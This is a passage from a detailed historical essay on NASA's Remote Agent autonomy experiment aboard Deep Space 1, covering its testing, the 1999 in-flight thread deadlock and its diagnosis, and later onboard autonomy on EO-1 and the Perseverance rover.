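It was too late to redesign all the tests, so the developers arranged the two-day scenario to avoid the troublesome combinations. They concentrated on testing whether the planner could produce a new plan whenever it might need one. A new plan could start at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. Using their knowledge of the model, the developers identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between those moments.

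These tests revealed two more bugs. The developers concluded that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of the possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the 48 hours, and called the chance of such a failure extremely low. That is fair if a new plan is equally likely to be needed at any moment, but the failures that require one may cluster around particular activities, such as starting the engine. The developers also prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if the planner failed, which would help even if the estimate was wrong.

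### When to leave a bug alone

Throughout 1998 the developers looked for bugs to fix. From January 1999 they had to take each proposed fix to a change control board of senior team members, who reviewed the lines of code and voted. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Closer to the flight, the Deep Space 1 project also set up its own board to review changes.

The board became stricter because every fix altered a program that had already been tested several times. A small correction could cause a new problem elsewhere, and there was less and less time to repeat the tests on realistic equipment. The board often preferred to keep a known bug and restrict the scenario or its inputs so that the bug would not appear. The team sometimes added a flight rule to avoid a situation that the model handled badly, even though Remote Agent was supposed to reduce the need for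 people to work around such problems by hand.

This policy kept the test results relevant, since the software that flew was close to what the team had tested. It protected the probe only from bugs the team knew about and could avoid. The project followed similar reasoning during the flight in May, when it declined to send a fix for the timing bug.

### The ground planner, the rehearsals and the skipped run

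The spacecraft team was least comfortable with the planner, so the developers ran an identical copy on the ground. It received telemetry from the probe, and the asteroid list and estimates of how long turns would take from the Papabed. Operators could use the copy to see what the onboard planner was likely to do, as long as both planners had the same information. The developers also produced a file of predicted events so the right specialists could be at their stations when Remote Agent was due to act.

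The operations team held two rehearsals on the Hotbench. The first covered the opening hours of the 12-hour run, mainly to practice starting Remote Agent. The second covered the whole two-day scenario, with operators watching the main events and taking breaks between them. The rehearsals exposed shortcomings in the display tools, which the developers fixed before the flight.

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, beginning on May 10. The probe's unplanned standby on May 6 used up the first week, and managers took back the third to prepare for the asteroid encounter. With one week left, they agreed to skip the 12-hour run and go straight to the two-day scenario.

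Bernard and colleagues treat this decision as strong evidence that the project had come to trust Remote Agent. The shortage of time at least partly explains it, because the two-day scenario would test far more of the software. But managers could have allowed only the 12-hour run, and instead chose to let the onboard planner take part from the beginning.

They could make that choice without believing that Remote Agent would work perfectly. In the CoRecursive interview, Garret recalled that the safeguards made losing the spacecraft very unlikely even if Remote Agent failed. The experiment itself had less protection. Without the shorter run, the team would have no evidence from space about the Executive and Livingstone before adding the planner and the engine, and a serious failure could use up their last week.

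## May 1999: the flight, the deadlock and what the operators did

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17, 1999, a telemetry packet reached Earth and confirmed that Remote Agent had control of Deep Space 1. Controllers had handed over the probe with a single command, which Rayman recorded in that evening's log as RX2DYX01. The two-day scenario was due to end on Wednesday morning. The Remote Agent team watched it around the clock, while the flight team concentrated on the main events.

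### An unexpected search and a stuck camera

The planner soon started on its first plan, and the developers followed its search on a graph of search depth against the number of intermediate plans examined. A search that never undoes a choice produces a straight diagonal line. The day before, the developers had run what they believed was the same problem on the Papabed, their ground computer with the real flight software. On the probe, the line strayed much further from the diagonal, so the planner was undoing far more choices than it had on the ground.

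This worried the developers, because a planner that keeps backtracking may run out of time, and they knew of no difference in conditions that would explain it. The planner still produced a correct plan. The developers later traced the discrepancy to the file listing asteroids to photograph. The probe's copy differed from the Papabed's, so the two planners had been solving slightly different problems.

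Nayak and colleagues present the episode as a success because the planner coped with a last-minute change in its goals, but nobody had intended that change. The mismatch also made the ground copy of the planner less useful for predicting what the onboard planner would do.

Bernard and colleagues had been asking operators to accept software whose exact behavior was unpredictable, but they became uneasy themselves as soon as the planner departed from what they had seen in tests. They called their discomfort "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy." They answered those critics that this combination of pictures was new, but they had tested how the planner handled each picture. That defense was reasonable once someone had found the different file. Until then, the developers could see only that the search was different, and a malfunction might have looked the same.

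The rest of Monday followed the scenario. When the simulated fault kept the camera from turning off, Remote Agent retried several times and then made a second plan that left the camera on. Under this plan, Remote Agent turned the probe toward each of its target asteroids and took the pictures. The team had no contact with the probe during the imaging. Remote Agent then turned the probe to the direction needed for thrusting and started the ion engine.

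### The engine command that never came

Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, about 20 hours into the run, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop when expected. The Executive had stopped issuing commands sometime earlier that morning.

No alarm went off, and the team discovered the problem because an expected event did not happen. Remote Agent could stop and wait for help only if it detected that it had a problem. Livingstone, which monitored the hardware, found no fault because the hardware was working. The spacecraft was healthy, so its fault protection did not shut down Remote Agent.

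Telemetry quickly narrowed down the possibilities. Remote Agent sent a packet for each significant event, including messages between its own parts, and its components also sent regular signals that they were running. Bernard and colleagues write that they knew immediately that the program was still active but had stopped executing the plan in some unanticipated way. They could rule out that it had deliberately abandoned the plan or had failed to send just one command. The regular signals alone would have been misleading, because they continued while the plan was stuck.

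Some of the displays were less helpful. One showed the plan as colored timelines and inferred its progress from telemetry, but it could not handle missing packets and produced some wrong conclusions during the flight. About 2,000 members of the public had subscribed to automatic e-mail summaries of events on the probe. The developers had designed these for the planned scenario, so the summaries did not describe the stall accurately.

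The operators could have ended the run at once with the off command. That would have been cautious for the spacecraft, but it would have erased the stalled program's internal state, the best evidence of what had gone wrong. Rayman wrote that because the craft was safe, the team decided to avoid anything that might compromise the diagnosis. They sent several commands to examine Remote Agent before sending any that might change it, and some of the replies contained clues to the cause.

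They could do this because the Executive still accepted low-level commands while its plan was blocked. In his interview with CoRecursive, Garret recalled that the team first asked for a list of the running processes and what each was waiting for. The reply showed a process waiting for something that should already have happened. According to Garret, several layers of management had to approve each batch of commands before a trained operator sent it.

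Garret, who warned that his memory of the details was fuzzy, wrongly remembered the probe as 150 million miles away, with an hour's wait for each reply. Rayman's log for May 19 gives a distance of nearly 76 million miles and a radio round trip of just over 13.5 minutes. The team could therefore have asked several questions in a day, although the discussions and approvals probably took longer than the signals.

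According to the technical reports, people queried the stalled program about its internal state and worked out the cause themselves. Being able to query it while it was stuck was an unusual advantage, but Remote Agent had not detected that anything was wrong. JPL gave the program more credit in a press release that June, claiming that it had itself provided all the clues and could diagnose its own problems.

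Operators on the ground ended the run by command at 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of JPL's status report. By then Remote Agent had met about 70 percent of its objectives. JPL later counted the run as 29 hours long, but the plan had been stuck for at least the last nine hours.

A backup command turned off the engine. Remote Agent had issued it when starting the engine, according to Rayman. The command worked because it did not depend on the Executive reaching the planned shutdown. Bernard and colleagues list a timer among the Executive's activities that would stop the engine after a maximum thrust time, and this may be the same safeguard. Rayman does not give the time of the shutdown, so it is unclear how much longer than planned the engine ran.

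### Two threads waiting for each other

By late Tuesday afternoon, the developers had found the cause in the code that carried out plans. Nayak and colleagues describe it as a missing critical section, which created a race condition between two threads of the Executive and led to a deadlock.

A thread is a series of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. The Executive's many threads shared one processor, and a scheduler switched between them, so one thread's steps could run between any two steps of another. In a race condition, the result depends on the order in which the steps run. Programmers can prevent this with a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt with conflicting steps. In a deadlock, each thread is waiting for something that only another waiting thread can provide.

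Threads in the Executive coordinated their work by signaling events. A thread waiting for an event slept until another thread signaled it. If the signal came while the first thread was still awake, that thread could miss it and go to sleep anyway. The programmers had anticipated this and gave each event a counter that increased with every signal. Before going to sleep, a thread compared the counter with the value it had recorded earlier. If the counter had changed, the thread carried on without sleeping.

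Havelund, Lowry and colleagues published the faulty loop in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, with neutral names in place of the real ones. The loop involved two threads, here called A and B. Thread A waited for event 1, which only B signaled, and B waited for event 2, which only A signaled. The table begins with both counters at 0 and both threads awake.

| Step | Harmless ordering | Fatal ordering |
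|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks the counter for event 1. It is still 0, so A will sleep. | A checks the counter for event 1. It is still 0, so A will sleep. |
| 2 | A goes to sleep. | B signals event 1. The counter rises to 1, but A is still awake, so the signal has no effect on it. |
| 3 | B signals event 1. The counter rises to 1 and A wakes. | B checks the counter for event 2. It is still 0, so B goes to sleep. |
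| 4 | B checks the counter for event 2. It is still 0, so B goes to sleep. | A goes to sleep because of its check in step 1. |
| 5 | A records the new count and signals event 2. B wakes, and the exchange continues. | Only B can wake A, and only A can wake B. |

If B had signaled before A checked the counter, that would also have been harmless, because A would have found the counter at 1 and skipped the sleep. The counter failed only if B signaled after A had checked it and before A was asleep, because A did not check again.

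The remedy was to put the check and the start of the sleep inside one critical section. B's signal would then come either before both steps, so that A would see the new count, or after both, so that the signal would wake A. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement*, a later paper on automated program checking, uses a small model of this bug as a test case and reports an eight-step path to the deadlock.

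### Why thousands of ground runs missed it

The gap between the check and the sleep was very short. Suppose it lasted 10 microseconds and B's signal was equally likely to come at any moment in a given second. The signal would then fall in the gap once in 100,000 times.

However, the timing of the signals was not random, because it depended on the processor, the operating system and the other tasks running at the time. Testers did not control the order in which the scheduler ran the threads, so they could not deliberately try each possible order. Repeating a scenario on the same equipment may also have produced much the same timing each time, in which case the roughly 3,000 ground runs provided much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would have. Many of the runs also used the cheaper, less realistic test platforms. But more time on realistic equipment might not have exposed the error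 either. According to Havelund and colleagues, it did not appear in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed.

The developers had also aimed their tests mainly at the spacecraft models, expecting these tests to exercise the general-purpose programs, such as the Executive, as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues later judged this approach reasonable for code that had stayed the same for years and had worked with many models, but not for newer code. A test that checks whether the Executive chooses the right command for a broken switch may never vary the timing between two of its threads.

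Garret gave a further reason for the deadlock in the CoRecursive interview. He had designed the language used to write the Executive so that its constructs would prevent deadlocks, and he recalled a formal proof that they did. But one programmer couldn't get the result he needed from those constructs, so he called a lower-level Lisp function that the guarantee didn't cover. Garret blamed himself for not warning the programmer against this.

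Garret's account explains how such an error could get into a program designed to exclude it, but it probably overstates how much anyone had proved. If he meant the formal analysis that colleagues at Ames did in 1997, that work covered only part of the Executive and found several errors in it.

### The same mistake in 1997

In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues examined part of the Executive with SPIN, a model checker. SPIN explores every possible order of steps in a simplified description of a program, including orders that the scheduler may not happen to produce during testing. If any order breaks a stated requirement, SPIN prints the steps that lead to the failure.

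The number of possible states grows very quickly with the size of a program, so the analysts reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model that included only a few tasks. SPIN could then check the model in 20 seconds or less, covering up to 200,000 states. Preparing the model took about 12 person-weeks, compared with roughly one week for the checking.

The model covered the Executive's locks on conditions such as "camera on." The analysts checked two requirements. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and every task that depended on a locked condition had to stop if that condition unexpectedly failed.

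They found five errors. One could leave a lock in place after its task had ended. If the condition failed while a task was releasing its lock, the Executive could interrupt the release. The programmers had protected the rest of the task's code against such interruptions, but not this step. Three other errors could prevent tasks from stopping when a condition failed, and the last made some code run twice, which was inefficient but harmless.

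One of the three had the same structure as the bug that stalled Remote Agent in flight. A background thread compared the locks with the actual state of the spacecraft. When it found nothing wrong, it checked the event counters for new activity and then went to sleep. If a condition failed between the check and the sleep, the thread missed the signal and did not detect the failure. The analysts recommended putting the check and the sleep in one critical section, which was also the remedy for the 1999 bug.

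The developers acknowledged the errors and told the analysts that testing would probably have missed them. Yet the same pattern appeared in code that a programmer wrote for another part of the Executive after the 1997 analysis had ended. Havelund and colleagues did not examine the new code because their purpose had been to evaluate the method, and they had neither the assignment nor the staff to check the whole Executive. The failure in flight is therefore weak evidence against model checking, but it shows the limits of checking one part of a program once.

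### Finding the bug over a weekend

The analysts at Ames heard about the stall on Tuesday, May 18, and offered to help. On Friday, the Remote Agent team gave them the Executive's source code without telling them where the error was. The analysts decided to look for it over the weekend, before the developers returned from mission control on Monday. They wanted to know whether their methods could have found the error before the flight.

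They divided into two groups. One read the code and picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday afternoon, it passed these lines to the other group and explained the structure of the code without identifying the suspected error. By Sunday morning, the second group had a simplified version in Java. The analysts used their own tool, Java PathFinder, to translate it into a form that SPIN could check, and SPIN found the deadlock that had occurred in space.

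They had begun developing the tool because translating the Executive by hand in 1997 had taken so long. The Executive was in Lisp, so they still had to rewrite the suspicious code in Java themselves, but the piece was small and simplifying it took about two hours.

The analysts had heard that the failure involved messages exchanged between a planning process and the Executive. Members of both groups also recognized the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search. People found the suspicious loop by reading the code, and the model checker then proved that it could deadlock. Havelund and colleagues describe this as a good use of model checking, to answer a specific question about a small piece of code.

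The developers had already found the bug in less than a day, but they had a stalled program they could inspect to see what it was waiting for. Model checking does not need a failure to work from, so engineers can use it before a launch. Bernard and colleagues concluded that future teams should formally check programs like the Executive. Checking them would be expensive, but many missions could share the cost by reusing the same programs with different models.

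Java PathFinder remained in use long after the mission. *Petrify* (2026), a paper on a newer way of checking Java programs, uses it as a baseline for finding deadlocks and calls it a mature tool with more than 20 years of history.

### A new scenario without a patch

The developers identified the bug on Tuesday afternoon, with three days left in the only week they had. They wrote a patch and designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. They built and tested both overnight on the Papabed in about 10 hours.

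They presented the proposal to the Deep Space 1 project on Wednesday. According to Nayak and colleagues, the project accepted the new scenario but refused to send the patch because it had not been tested extensively enough. The approval may still have been conditional, since Rayman wrote in his log that evening that the team would attempt the run only if further analysis showed that the risk from the bug was acceptable.

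One night of testing was enough to trust a new scenario but not a patch, because the scenario left the code unchanged. It gave Remote Agent new goals, which the program was built to turn into plans, so the earlier tests and the first day in space still counted as evidence. The patch would have changed the code that carried out every plan, which raised the same objection as the late fixes the change board had rejected before the flight. Even a correction of this kind can cause a new deadlock if a thread goes to sleep inside a critical section without letting other threads in.

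The managers also knew that if the old bug recurred, the Executive would stop issuing commands, the craft would remain healthy, and controllers could end the run. The safeguards had already worked in a real failure during the first run. Nobody could predict the effects of an unknown error in the patch with the same confidence. The developers tested a procedure that would let them meet most of the remaining objectives if the deadlock returned.

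The project's estimate of the risk was less convincing. The project considered another deadlock very unlikely within six hours because the bug had never appeared on the ground, but that had also been true before the first deadlock. If the danger was constant, one deadlock in about 20 hours of flight would suggest roughly a one in four chance of another within six hours, though a single event is a poor basis for an estimate and the true figure may have been far lower. The decision did not depend much on the exact figure, because the developers would have lost only part of an experiment and a second deadlock was unlikely to endanger the probe.

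Nayak and colleagues took the project's quick acceptance of the scenario as further evidence that the project had confidence in Remote Agent. Nayak also told JPL that a ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan by hand. The onboard planner saved that work, but it still needed a mission profile, the file in which operators specify the goals. Bernard and colleagues admit that writing one was a "black art" that only one or two members of their team could perform. The team responded so quickly partly because these experts were available that night.

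According to the reports from 1999, the team diagnosed the stalled program remotely, ended the run that afternoon, and flew again on Friday with the bug still in place. Some later accounts contradict this. *Very Remote Debugging*, which draws on an essay Garret wrote in 2002, describes the team fixing the running code from Earth. Garret told CoRecursive that the team sent an event to free the stalled program, which then continued through the scenario.

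### The second run and the lost message

Remote Agent took control again on the morning of Friday, May 21. The six-hour scenario included engine thrusting, two back-to-back plans and three simulated faults, each requiring a different kind of response.

An electronics unit appeared to fail, and Remote Agent restored it by reactivating it. A sensor then gave a false reading, and Remote Agent correctly traced the fault to the sensor rather than the device it was measuring. Finally, one of the small thrusters that controlled the probe's orientation appeared to be stuck closed, and Remote Agent switched to a control mode that did not need that thruster.

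An unplanned problem occurred when Remote Agent tried to start the ion engine. The Executive sent a command to prepare the engine and waited for confirmation. Rayman reports that the engine behaved correctly, but the confirmation never reached Remote Agent. The Executive therefore sent the engine no further commands and went on with the rest of the plan. The engine did not thrust that day.

Bernard and colleagues write that a message from one of the monitors disappeared somewhere between the flight software and the manager program that relayed messages to Remote Agent. They had not found the cause when they published their report in February 2000. As on Tuesday, the telemetry helped them quickly narrow the problem down to a message that the flight software had either not sent or not delivered.

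The lost message left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. No later message corrected it, because the monitors did not regularly repeat their current values. The developers knew about this weakness before the flight. Repeating the values periodically would have prevented the problem, but they had considered that beyond the scope of the experiment.

The timeline display on the ground could also be wrong after missing a single packet. On the probe, the error was harmless because the Executive had stopped at a point where the engine was safe, and because the remaining activities could proceed without thrust. The error might have been more serious if other activities had depended on the incorrect estimate.

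This time the operators let Remote Agent continue. Unlike the deadlock, the lost message had stopped only the engine's startup, and the rest of the plan was still running. Remote Agent completed the scenario and achieved the remaining objectives.

### What "100 percent" counted

JPL announced that the experiment had met 100 percent of its objectives. These came from a formal list that the developers had drawn up before the flight, and both runs counted toward the total. Nayak and colleagues give separate objectives for each of the three main programs:

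- The planner had to produce plans on board, drop low-priority goals that it could not fit in, make a new plan after a failure, prepare one plan while another was running, and accept changes to its goals from the ground.
- The Executive had to carry out plans made on board and on the ground, ask for new plans, accept low-level commands, respond when a plan failed, and maintain required conditions despite faults.
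- Livingstone had to confirm that commands had worked, diagnose faults and propose repairs, and accept corrections from the ground about the state of the hardware.

The list described abilities that Remote Agent had to demonstrate in flight. It did not require a minimum running time without a failure, so a run that ended early could still meet most of the objectives. Rayman explained that the missing engine activity on Friday did not matter because Remote Agent had already started the engine earlier in the week. But Remote Agent never carried out a planned engine shutdown in space, because it stalled before the shutdown on Tuesday and the engine never started thrusting on Friday.

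The simulated faults were a fair test of the diagnostic software in one respect, because Remote Agent received the false readings as if they were real and had to find its own response. But the engineers had chosen all four faults in advance and tested the responses on the ground. The two unplanned problems were both software faults of a kind the experiment was not designed to handle.

Finding the deadlock was a useful result for a mission meant to test new technology. Muscettola told JPL that its sudden appearance showed why the team had tested the software in space and not only on the ground. Remote Agent met its objectives, which were to show that it could do what its developers had promised. But a manager estimating how often it would stall during a two-year mission had about 26 hours of working flight time as evidence, with one deadlock and one lost message.

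## After Remote Agent: Earth Observing-1 and the Mars rovers

Remote Agent's developers disagreed about how the experiment affected autonomy at NASA. In 1999, Nayak and colleagues wrote that it had made mission teams more willing to fly highly autonomous systems. In the summary of a 2012 talk, Garret called the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" and said it was the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since.

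The flights that followed fit neither view well. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, list the planning programs that had run on board a spacecraft. Remote Agent ran for 48 hours. Planning software later ran on the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) for more than 12 years, between 2003 and 2017. Two small satellites also ran planners, IPEX for 14 months and ASTERIA for about two weeks. When Garret gave his talk, autonomy software had been the main system for operating EO-1 for more than seven years.

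His statement is more accurate for missions to other planets. The next one on the list is the Perseverance rover, which began scheduling its own days on Mars in October 2023, 24 years after Remote Agent. Nayak and colleagues wrote too early to see what other missions would do, and Garret had left JPL by 2000, so he watched most of the later decisions from outside JPL.

### Why managers turned autonomy down

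Freed and colleagues reported that, around 2005, mission managers still rejected most software of this kind, and that Remote Agent and EO-1 were only partial exceptions. Managers had cut Remote Agent's run to a short, non-critical period, and they allowed the autonomy software onto EO-1 only after the satellite had finished its planned mission.

Freed and colleagues thought the managers' distrust was easy to understand. Autonomy software usually came out of a research project, where the need to publish influenced what it could do and its quality was unlikely to meet flight standards. Otherwise a team wrote it for one mission, and that mission was the first to use it. Aircraft makers can test complicated automation in many flights before airlines rely on it. A pilot can take over immediately, and little is lost by abandoning a flight. Spacecraft engineers rarely have any of these advantages.

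These objections would have applied to any onboard planner in 1999, whether or not Remote Agent had stalled. That weakens Garret's claim that the experiment itself caused the long gap, although the deadlock may well have confirmed what skeptics already thought.

A long record of use would answer most of the objections, because it would give engineers time to find bugs, study failures and train people on the software. But the software has to fly before it can build that record, so Freed and colleagues wanted managers to be able to hand over control in small steps instead of taking a "leap of faith." A manager might first let the software adjust the timing of commands, then their order, then the method for reaching a goal, and only later the choice of goals. Remote Agent had offered similar stages, but its week in space was too short to work through them.

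Freed and colleagues conceded that the early steps may not save money or raise productivity. A team that still checks every plan by hand gains little when the software shifts a command by a few seconds. A manager who proceeds cautiously may have to pay for several steps before seeing a return, and a short mission may end before then.

### How EO-1 changed its own plans

EO-1 photographed the Earth from low orbit. Its autonomy software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, was originally meant for a different satellite, TechSat-21. When that launch became uncertain, the developers moved the software to EO-1 and had it ready for a first test flight in about 18 months. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) reports that the developers reused over 80 percent of the flight code but had to redo all the models of the spacecraft.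 Remote Agent's developers had hoped for this kind of reuse when they separated their search programs from the facts about Deep Space 1.

The software analyzed images on board for signs of volcanic activity, flooding or changes in ice. Some of the detectors used support vector machines, which learn from labeled examples to tell two categories apart. If a detector found one of these signs, the software could request another observation.

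Chien and colleagues give an example from May 7, 2004. At 13:40 Greenwich time, EO-1 photographed Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica. The image analysis finished at 14:47 and found increased heat. By 15:03, without involving anyone on the ground, the planner had scheduled a second look and dropped an observation of the Italian volcano Stromboli to make room. A summary reached the ground at 15:58, and the satellite photographed Erebus again at 20:10.

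Before the software flew, downlinking and processing an image normally took one to two weeks, and operators planned observations 5 to 12 days ahead. A follow-up image could therefore come 12 to 26 days after the first. People could speed this up for an important target with considerable effort, so the fairest comparison is with routine targets.

Three programs divided the work. A planner called CASPER scheduled activities and reacted to events over tens of minutes. An executive called SCL turned each activity into commands and reacted within seconds. EO-1's original flight software then carried out the commands.

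CASPER kept a full schedule at all times and repaired it, whereas Remote Agent had built each plan by filling gaps in an incomplete one. When a new request or an unexpected reading created conflicts, such as two activities that needed the same instrument, CASPER picked one conflict, tried a change that might remove it, and checked the schedule again, repeating this until no conflicts remained. Repairing the schedule suited a computer with only about 4 million instructions per second available for the autonomy software, because a small change in circumstances usually required only a small change in the plan. A week's schedule could contain more than 5,000 activities.

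CASPER could also search for the best schedule, but on EO-1 the developers instead used a simpler scheme that deleted observations when they conflicted and tried to add them back later if there was room. This scheme needed less computing, and people could predict its behavior more easily.

### Stopping unsafe commands

The developers assumed that the planner might make mistakes, so they had each program check the one above it. CASPER checked requests from the image analysis and from operators. SCL checked CASPER's activities, then checked the spacecraft's condition again just before sending each command. The original fault protection could reject a dangerous command from any source, including people. Operators could also block all of the autonomy software's commands, or shut the software down, through the program that linked it to the flight software.

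Specialists in each subsystem listed the ways the software might damage the satellite. For each hazard, the team considered safeguards in the operating procedures and in all three programs, and added every one it could with reasonable effort. The table shows two of the hazards from *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005).

| Safeguard | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument faces the sun |
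|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | Check that a turn-off command follows each turn-on command in time | Check where the craft points while the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans both commands together, within the time limit | Plans turns only while the covers are closed |
| SCL | Times the instrument and turns it off if necessary | Refuses to start a turn while the covers are open |
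| Flight software | Shuts down the instrument | Puts the craft in safe mode |

Having four safeguards helps less if they rely on the same wrong fact. For example, one instrument, Hyperion, had a limit of 19 minutes of continuous use. An error in the document that gave this limit could have entered both CASPER's model and SCL's rules. The team reduced this risk by having CASPER plan observations that EO-1 had already made and comparing its commands with the ones operators had sent. A difference in the order of two commands could mean that the model lacked a constraint. The developers also played back the satellite's recorded telemetry to check whether their software predicted the same changes.

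Remote Agent's developers had written most of their models before Deep Space 1 launched, so they had no such record to compare them with. EO-1's long service gave its developers better evidence. A failure would also have mattered less, because the satellite had already completed the mission NASA built it for. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they could take more risk than they could have on a newly launched mission.

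The team extended the software's control in phases, as Freed and colleagues recommended. It ran the first onboard experiments in 2003. By May 2004, the satellite could respond to Erebus without help, and in November 2004 the software became the main system for operating EO-1.

### Early commands and unexplained changes

Some of the planner's problems came from differences between the schedule and what the satellite was actually doing. For example, if an instrument had to be on at 10:00, the executive sent the command a little early because the equipment took time to respond. If the instrument came on before 10:00, the measured power use already included it, but the schedule still showed its power use starting at 10:00, so the planner counted the same power twice. In the worst case, the planner predicted a shortage later in the day and deleted activities to prevent it, even though the shortage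 would have disappeared from its forecast at 10:00.

Operators could cause similar trouble by sending commands directly to the satellite. The autonomy software detected changes it could not explain and might rearrange much of the schedule in response. Pell and colleagues had foreseen in 1998 that ground commands could conflict with onboard plans. Chien and colleagues thought the software should restrain its response to such changes, but a fault can also look like an unexplained change, so the software would need to distinguish the changes made by people.

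The experience also led JPL and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to begin work on supervisory programs that could detect and correct errors in other software, such as a planner or executive. Remote Agent had no such program to detect its deadlock in 1999.

### What EO-1 gained

Chien and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in the science return for each megabyte that EO-1 sent to Earth. The satellite could send only the hot part of a volcano image or a map of a flood's extent instead of the whole image. Each megabyte therefore contained far more of what scientists wanted, though they did not necessarily learn a hundred times as much overall. Sending less data is valuable when the radio link limits a mission, but less so if scientists later need the parts of the image that the software left out.

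By automating much of the planning and command writing, the software cut operating costs by more than $1 million a year. According to Chien and colleagues, this was instrumental in extending EO-1's mission from 2005 to 2007. Managers who let the software take over accepted a risk, but they also helped keep the satellite in service.

### Automatic driving on Mars

Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021 with automatic driving software called AutoNav. The software uses pairs of camera images to build a height map of the ground ahead, then chooses a path that avoids rocks and steep slopes. In the summer of 2023, the rover crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak. The straight route was 520 meters long, but Mars Daily's *Autonomous systems help NASA's Perseverance do more science on Mars* reports that the rover drove 759 meters, largely because AutoNav steered around rocks invisible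 in the orbital images planners had used.

Perseverance had driven about 90 percent of its distance autonomously by its 1,312th Martian day, or sol, compared with about 6.2 percent for the earlier rover Curiosity, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also puts Perseverance's share at over 90 percent, based on 42.3 kilometers of driving up to December 11, 2025. But its breakdown by driving mode shows that the rover was free to steer around obstacles for only about 75 percent of that distance.

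| Mode | The rover's freedom | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles and forbidden zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth but stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth whatever its cameras detect | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

The higher figure may include drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but followed a path sent from Earth. Even by the stricter measure, the change since Curiosity is very large. Maimone and colleagues attribute it partly to a second computer with a special processor for camera images and partly to a mission plan that allows long drives between sampling sites. On June 19, 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 meters, a record for one day, and steered itself for 403 of them.

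People still choose the destination and the general route. They also mark "keepout zones" that the rover must not enter, and set limits on how far it may tilt and how much its wheels may slip. These limits can determine whether AutoNav is usable. The rover arrived with its tilt limit set at 16 degrees, which engineers had based on a test vehicle's worst results in pure sand. That was enough for nearly all driving on the crater floor, but for two months in 2024 the ground was too steep or rocky for AutoNav to drive at all. Engineers then used simulations with many random variations to show that they could safely raise some limits, and the rover later became the first to climb slopes of more than 20 degrees with automatic navigation.

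AutoNav judges the shape of the ground well, but *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that a geometric map cannot fully predict wheel slip. Human drivers also misjudged slip in the fall of 2024, on a hill called Summerland Trail. The slope looked harmless and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before, but the sand gave so little grip that several drives stopped early. The drivers noticed rocks showing through on the north side of the hill and guessed that it would be less slippery. They got the rover there partly by driving it backward and across the slope.

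Sometimes the drivers have to relax a safeguard. Perseverance measures its movement by comparing successive camera images, and it normally stops if the comparison keeps failing. Late in 2024, it reached ground so featureless that the comparison failed 34 times in 75 meters, and two drives ended early. For the next drive, the planners turned off the automatic stop and instead required one successful comparison every 20 meters. The ground was firm, and they knew from the design specifications that the rover could free itself even if its wheels turned the equivalent of 20 meters without moving it forward. The failures stopped after 26 meters, when the rover reached ground with more features.

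### Finding its own position

Until 2026, uncertainty about its position limited how far the rover could drive without help. Small errors in the image comparisons added up, and on a long drive the rover's estimate could be off by up to 35 meters. If there was a hazard anywhere the rover might be, it might stop early. It then sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it to orbital images and sent back the correct position. This could take a day or more. The longest autonomous drive was 699.9 meters over three days, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*.

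On February 2, 2026, Perseverance did the matching itself for the first time in regular operations. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that the program takes about two minutes and finds the position to within about 25 centimeters. Engineers had tested it on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right position every time. That is strong evidence, though it is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent.

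The program runs on a commercial processor that Perseverance had used to communicate with its helicopter, Ingenuity. Because the processor isn't built to withstand radiation and some of its memory is faulty, the rover runs the calculation more than once and accepts the result only if two answers agree to within about 10 centimeters. Maimone and colleagues report that the first attempt on February 2 failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical positions, which the rover accepted. Requiring two answers to agree protects against random memory errors, but the program could still give the same wrong position twice if the landscape resembled the wrong part of the map.

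### Choosing rocks to study

After a long drive, the science team used to have to wait for pictures of the rover's new surroundings before choosing a target. A program called AEGIS can choose one on board. According to *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, it searches wide-angle images for suitable targets for SuperCam, a set of instruments that studies the chemistry and minerals of rocks at a scale of millimeters. The rover can make the observation during a drive or just after it, without contacting Earth.

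AEGIS only picks the rock. People have already decided where the rover is going and what SuperCam can do there. If AEGIS picks an uninteresting one, the mission loses a little time and energy, and scientists can select another target once the pictures arrive.

### Scheduling the rover's day

For its first two and a half years, Perseverance carried out activities at fixed times. Operators could not predict exactly how long an activity would take or how cold the rover would be, so they left generous margins. If a drive finished early, the rover often stayed awake with nothing to do, using power it could have saved.

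JPL began developing an onboard planner in 2016 and put it into regular use on October 5, 2023. Operators send the planner a list of activities. According to JPL slides, operators mark each activity as mandatory or optional, specify which activities depend on others, and set limits on the battery's charge and the amount of data. The planner decides when to start each activity, warm up motors and instruments, and put the rover to sleep.

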